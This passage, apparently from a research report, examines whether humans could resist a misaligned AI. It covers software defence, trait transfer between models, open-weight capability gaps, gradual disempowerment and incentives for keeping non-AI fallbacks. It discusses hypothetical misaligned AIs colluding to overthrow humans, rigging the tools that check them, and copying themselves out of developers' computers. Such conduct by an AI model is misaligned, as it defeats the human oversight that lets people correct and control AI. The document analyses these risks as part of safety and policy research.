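The table also shows why Buterin's optimism about software depends on defenders fixing nearly every flaw. If a single flaw is enough to get in, a defender who has fixed 90 out of 100 is still highly vulnerable. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find the same flaws as one another, which would help the defender, because an attacker who used exactly the same tool as the developer would find nothing new.

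Some recent evidence favours defenders. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. But planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones an expert attacker would use.

Repairs also protect only the people who install them, so even the best AI bug-finder can't help a pump controller that nobody has updated for ten years. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more recent sign that defenders are still far from fixing everything.

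### Would the defenders' AI be independent?

Having many AI companies doesn't guarantee that any of their AIs would take people's side. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Buterin that even if there were hundreds of companies, they would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so all the models could have the same fault.

Faults can also pass from one model to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference passed on only when both models started from the same or nearly the same base model, so defenders could reduce the risk by using a model with a different origin.

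Different models may still share suppliers. One company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, and many developers rent computers from the same few cloud providers. An opponent that tampered with the chips or took over a cloud provider could disable several supposedly independent AIs at once.

Even AIs with different origins might work together against people. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people can't rely on playing AIs off against one another once the AIs can reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's reply, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences could probably agree to overthrow people and divide the spoils.

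But one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans, and a single defector could expose the whole plot. If three AIs had a 90 per cent chance of taking over and sharing everything equally, and would get nothing if they failed, each would have an expected share of 30 per cent. An AI that cared only about its expected share should then prefer any offer of more than 30 per cent from humans, provided that it trusted them to keep their promise.

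Finnveden doubts that people would make a credible offer that large, and says that giving away so much of the future would be a serious loss in itself. Davidson thinks some AIs might accept far less, if resources beyond a small amount mattered little to them. He adds that people can use courts to back their promises, while AIs that plan to break the law have little reason to trust one another.

But people would also have to trust the AI. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and it could rig any tool it gave them for checking its behaviour. If two AIs accused each other of treachery, people might not be able to tell which was lying. Davidson hopes that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

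### How far behind are models that anyone can run?

Open-weight models offer some independence from AI companies, because people can run them on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on a combined index of many tests by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at three months.

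Open-weight models are further behind closed models in computer security, where defenders would need them most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable as closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

Kokotajlo fears that defenders who were six months behind would lose, at least while AI was improving as fast as in his scenario. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson replies that a hostile AI would need years to build factories and robots, so a six-month delay might not matter much. They may both be right about different attacks, because six months matters more in a contest to find software flaws than in one to build power stations.

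The measured gap may also be smaller than the real one, because companies have unreleased models that outside researchers can't test, and a rogue AI might be one of them. A published model may still have hidden faults. Buterin still thinks open-weight models can help prevent one AI from getting far ahead of the others, and Kokotajlo agrees that this makes it riskier to oppose open-weight models.

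### Is this human capacity, or dependence on another AI?

If people need constant help from one AI to resist another, they have changed which AI they depend on. They may be better off, as Menelik was when he bought rifles from Italy's rivals, but their safety now depends on the loyalty of the AI that helps them.

AI can also help people make things that no longer need it. Once somebody has installed an air filter, it can't change sides:

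| Defence | What AI contributes | What remains if people switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Air filters and ultraviolet lamps** | Better designs, cheaper production | The full protection, until parts wear out |
| **Software with a proof that people can check** | Finding flaws, writing the proof | The full protection, until somebody changes the software |
| **A personal assistant that checks messages** | Judging each message | Whatever scepticism people have kept |
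| **Automatic defence against drones** | Spotting and shooting down each drone | Very little, unless crews can aim by hand |

Filters and proofs add to human capacity if people can check and maintain them. For message checking and drone defence, people would need to be able to run the AI on chips and power that they control, test its loyalty without relying on what it says, replace it with a model of different origin, and decide which of its actions were too dangerous to allow without approval. They would have to be able to do all of this without the AI's help. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, thinks people's ability to tell whether an AI is loyal matters more than their ability to build a loyal, human-level AI themselves.

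A practical test would be to switch off the defending AI for a month, without warning the people who rely on it, and see whether they could cope with a different model or without AI. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar aim under the name "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

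People who can do more for themselves can also be more careful about which AI they trust. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance of winning a conflict if an AI helps them loyally, and no chance if it betrays them. If they have only a 10 per cent chance alone, they should accept its help unless they think it is more than 83 per cent likely to betray them. If they could raise their chance alone to 40 per cent, they could refuse help from any AI that seemed more than 33 per cent likely to betray them.

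A company in conflict with a model that it hosts may need other AI only to watch for suspicious behaviour, and an older, weaker model that the company understands better could be enough. The case of scattered copies of a rogue AI is closest to Christiano's example, because people would still control most of the world's chips and could use far more AI for defence than the copies could use for attack.

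If an AI were embedded in the economy, people might have no other AI that could run the same services, unless they had trained one beforehand and kept it separate. Christiano assumes that people start with 80 per cent of resources, but they would no longer have that share against a superior AI with its own industry. Copying the AI's strategy would then preserve a small share at best, and only if the AI let people keep the factories they needed to copy it.

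## Would competing firms and states pay to keep independent capabilities?

Every defence against an AI, whether a store of spare parts or a second AI kept in reserve, costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Firms and states that pay for such defences have to compete with others that don't.

### How delegation spreads

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe how competition could lead people to give up control to AI without anyone intending it. In their account, firms first use AI for emails and office administration. This makes them faster, so their rivals need AI to keep up. Managers then hand over projects, departments and eventually supply chains too large for anyone to follow. By then, people have lost the skills to take the work back, and stopping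 the AI would cut off their livelihoods. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

Suppose ten haulage firms employ human planners who could still route the lorries if an AI failed. The first firm values this ability at $1.5 million a year, the second at $2.5 million, and so on up to $10.5 million for the tenth. Each firm would save $2 million a year by handing the planning to AI. A firm that keeps its planners also loses $1 million a year in business for every rival that has switched.

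The first firm switches because it gains $2 million and gives up only $1.5 million. The second firm would have kept its planners, but it now gains $3 million by switching and gives up only $2.5 million. Each switch leads the next firm to switch, until all ten have. By then, no firm is taking business from another. Together they save $20 million a year, but they have given up planners they valued at $60 million. Nine of the ten would have been better off under a rule that made them all keep their planners.

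The figures are invented, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how strong this pressure is in practice. The pressure would be weak if AI did the job badly, or if customers would pay more for a firm that could work without AI.

Firms may also undervalue their planners. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that managers who see AI produce plausible work can mistake it for lasting ability, while the people who understood the work gradually leave. Firms see the savings in that year's accounts but may not notice the loss until something breaks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The pressure to delegate can therefore begin long before an AI can do the whole job.

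### When institutions no longer need people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that made "gradual disempowerment" a common term, asks what happens when a whole society delegates like this. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, who could refuse to work. States needed people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration, so governments had a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Cultures that left their members unable to feed themselves tended to die out.

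If AI does the work, all these reasons weaken. This has partly happened in states that live on oil revenue, where the government can more easily ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Losses in one area also spread to others. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and a government that hears less from them may do less to protect their income.

Governments usually pay for fallbacks when citizens can insist on them. Sienicki and Sienicki say that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. A country that can still feed itself and run its power grid without AI has kept one way to regain influence, but the public may lose the power to demand this capacity before people notice that they need it.

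### Would people let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power to well-aligned AI. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own the companies and the chips. If AIs earned money themselves, governments could tax it. For example, if AIs earned 80 per cent of all income and half of that went to people through taxes, people would have 60 per cent. Davidson thinks power would more likely end up with a few rich and powerful people. He guesses that a disaster in which all humans lose power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

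Income from property or taxes is less secure than it looks, however. Someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. If everyone lived like the pensioner, they would all depend on a state that no longer needed them. People can also keep formal power without real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. But the English kings' loss of power was easy to notice. Parliament's army defeated Charles I in a civil war, and Parliament had him executed.

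Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that scenarios in which societies gradually slide into disaster include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. Customers who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists. American dockworkers have already preserved human work by resisting automation. Their contract bars fully automated terminals from East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. But a union protects its members' jobs, which may not be the jobs a country would need in an emergency.

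Davidson also argues that people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerged, with help from powerful AI, and that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be a good outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Waiting is reasonable for problems that laws or taxes can fix, but it is a poor plan for skills, which take years to rebuild. It also assumes that people will recognise the problem, yet Davidson sketches a world in which most people choose AIs that play down the danger and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority.

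### A fallback that society needs and its owner won't buy

A firm may have no reason to pay for a fallback even if everyone understands the danger. Suppose a fallback for a water company costs $2 million a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an event in which it would be useful. It would then save the company $50 million and society as a whole, including the company, $500 million. The expected benefits per year are

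$$0.01 \times 50 = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 500 = 5$$

million dollars. The company would pay $2 million to gain half a million, so it declines, although society would gain $5 million. The company would buy the fallback only if the event had at least a 4 per cent chance of happening each year, while for society 0.4 per cent is enough.

A subsidy of slightly more than $1.5 million a year would persuade the company to keep the fallback, but making it pay for other people's losses might not. If the company is worth $100 million, it would go bankrupt before paying more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year, which is still less than the cost of the fallback.

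The manager who makes the decision has even less reason to pay for the fallback. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 5 per cent chance of happening within five years. A manager who cancels the fallback can save $10 million over that period and will probably have moved to another job before anyone needs it.

Politicians have a similar problem. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, but they found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on relief and not for spending on preparedness. Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that governments focus on visible crises and neglect slower, structural dangers. The loss of human skill is one of these slower dangers, since it causes no visible crisis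 until somebody needs the skill.

### When societies have paid for preparedness

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so after a total blackout engineers depend on a few plants that can start by themselves. Grid operators pay these plants to be ready. The British government requires that by the end of 2026 the grid operator be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. The cost is small compared with what customers pay for electricity, the operator can spread it over everybody's bills, and the plants can also earn money on ordinary days.

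A recent emergency also makes governments more willing to pay for backup. Portugal had two plants that could restart the grid when it lost power along with Spain in April 2025, and its government soon announced two more. But paying for backup doesn't guarantee that it will work. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, most of the plants contracted to restart the grid had failures themselves.

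Finland and Sweden show how preparedness can survive or disappear in similar countries. Finland has kept reserves of grain, fuel and medicine since the Cold War. It has long paid for them partly through a levy on energy, so the money doesn't depend entirely on each year's budget debate. Companies help plan the reserves. The law also requires owners of large new buildings to include shelters, and the country's shelters now have room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Sweden closed most of its emergency stores when the danger seemed to have passed, and began rebuilding its civil defence after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Finland had more reason to keep paying because it shares a long border with Russia, but the levy and the building law also made it harder to stop.

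Seeds are the cheapest of these reserves to keep. Norway spent about $9 million building the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 and now holds more than 1.3 million samples. During the Syrian war, a research centre lost access to its seed bank in Aleppo. In 2015 it withdrew the duplicates it had stored in the vault. It was able to grow new seed from them and later send copies back because its staff still knew how to grow and store the crops.

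A fallback for AI would need some of the same support. A legal duty stops rivals from undercutting those who pay, and a levy protects the funding when people forget why it is needed. But maintaining human capacity is more like Finland's preparedness than Svalbard's vault, because a team that can run a power grid needs wages and regular practice, while seeds can stay frozen for decades. The team also has to compete with an AI that does the same work every day at lower cost.

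### What should governments require?

One proposal is to make people practise without AI. The cost depends on how good AI is. If people spend a share q of their working time without it, and AI lets them produce m times as much in the rest, the share of output they lose is

$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If AI makes people 50 per cent more productive, requiring them to work without it one day in five reduces output by about 7 per cent. If it makes them ten times as productive, the same rule reduces output by 18 per cent. Opposition to the rule would therefore grow as people came to depend more on AI. Park and colleagues' simulation also suggests that one day a week may not be enough to maintain their skills.

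A small team would be much cheaper. If 2 per cent of staff worked entirely without AI and were otherwise as productive as their colleagues, the employer would lose at most 2 per cent of its output. Governments could require such teams for water, power and hospitals, where the difference between private and public benefit is largest. They could also require enough staff to fully operate by hand the few controls that have to work immediately. Inspectors would have to test these teams with unannounced drills, because an employer could otherwise fill them with people who had never done the work without AI.

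Governments could also require companies to have several suppliers. Since January 2025, a European Union law on digital resilience has required banks to plan how they would stop using the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A bank can meet this requirement by planning to switch to another company's software, so the law doesn't ensure that anybody can do the work without AI.

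### Independence from a foreign supplier

Many governments want AI of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make advanced AI chips at home, because so many now come from Taiwan, where a war or blockade could cut off the supply. A national model would have helped other countries in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to cut off access to two models everywhere.

But a hospital that can't treat patients without a French model in a French data centre depends on AI as much as one that relies on an American model. National AI may even increase dependence, since a government that has spent billions on a model will want its hospitals and ministries to use it. The protection each measure offers depends on what has gone wrong:

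| | A foreign government cuts off a supplier | One model turns out to be dangerous | People can't trust any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second supplier** | Helps if it is in another country | Helps if its model has a different origin | No help |
| **National AI** | Helps | Helps if it isn't the dangerous model | No help |
| **Staff who work without AI** | Keep a reduced service going | Keep a reduced service going | Keep a reduced service going |

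Hendrycks and colleagues don't resolve this problem. They warn that AI could become as hard to switch off as the power grid, but they also say that a country's strength will depend partly on how successfully it adopts AI, and they call AI weapons increasingly essential.

Their plan for deterrence does give states a selfish reason to keep fallbacks. They think rival powers will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could bring one state dominance, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. A country that couldn't function without its data centres would be easy to threaten.

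### RAND's strategy for riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND (2026) want states to prepare for a dangerous period instead of trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it survives and can still respond, for instance with missiles on submarines. That ability makes striking first less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI systems and their supporting infrastructure more resilient, and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI weapons as these change.

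This strategy requires less of governments than a treaty does, because a country can begin alone and benefits even if its rivals do nothing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr gives resilience a similar role but combines it with mutual restraint and reassurance between rivals, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

How well a country could ride out the dangerous years depends partly on how long a lead in AI lasts. RAND describes two views. In one, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, so a country that survives can recover its position. In the other, the leader can make its advantage permanent, and a country that survives may still have to live on the leader's terms.

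The strategy is aimed at rival states that use AI. A more resilient AI industry would also be harder to switch off, so some of this spending could help an AI that came into conflict with humans. Spending on hospitals and power grids that can run without AI would help against both rival states and such an AI.

### Is adoption slow enough for institutions to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread like electricity or the internet, at the pace organisations can change. Factory owners took almost 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and they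 expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it had helped with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. They still want governments to invest in resilience.

Figures from 2026 show that AI adoption is uneven. AI produced about 90 per cent of code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but only 17 per cent showed traces of AI in a sample of open-source AI research projects. The company may show how fast a determined employer can adopt AI, while the open-source figure misses any AI use that left no trace. Neither figure is much evidence about adoption in hospitals or waterworks, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest.

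The Pentagon, which has strict rules for approving software, needed 220 days to stop using Claude, even with an order from the Defense Secretary. An organisation can therefore come to depend on AI long before the average firm does. Software and military intelligence would matter a great deal in a conflict with an AI.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring for skills than for laws. If a job passes to AI over 30 years, the people who can do it retire one at a time, and the skill can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it. Institutions would have time to set up reserve teams, but they would still have to pay for them.

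### Who has a reason to pay?

Firms have the best incentives to pay for independent capabilities when the AI is a hosted model. Its developer loses money and customers if the model does harm, and business customers can often keep a second supplier at modest cost. Funding the effort to stop scattered copies of a rogue AI would be harder, because the owner of an infected computer pays to clean it while much of the benefit goes to other people. Governments would probably have to pay for the search for copies or require owners to help.

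The gap between the independent capabilities firms would pay for and those society needs is largest when an AI is embedded in the economy, and practising without the AI becomes more expensive as it improves. Governments would have to require this practice early, while skilled staff still exist and voters still have the power to insist on it. If a superior AI had its own industry, a firm would gain little from being able to operate without AI, so only states would have a reason to pay for defence. They would have to start before the AI built that industry, when the danger would be hardest to prove to voters.
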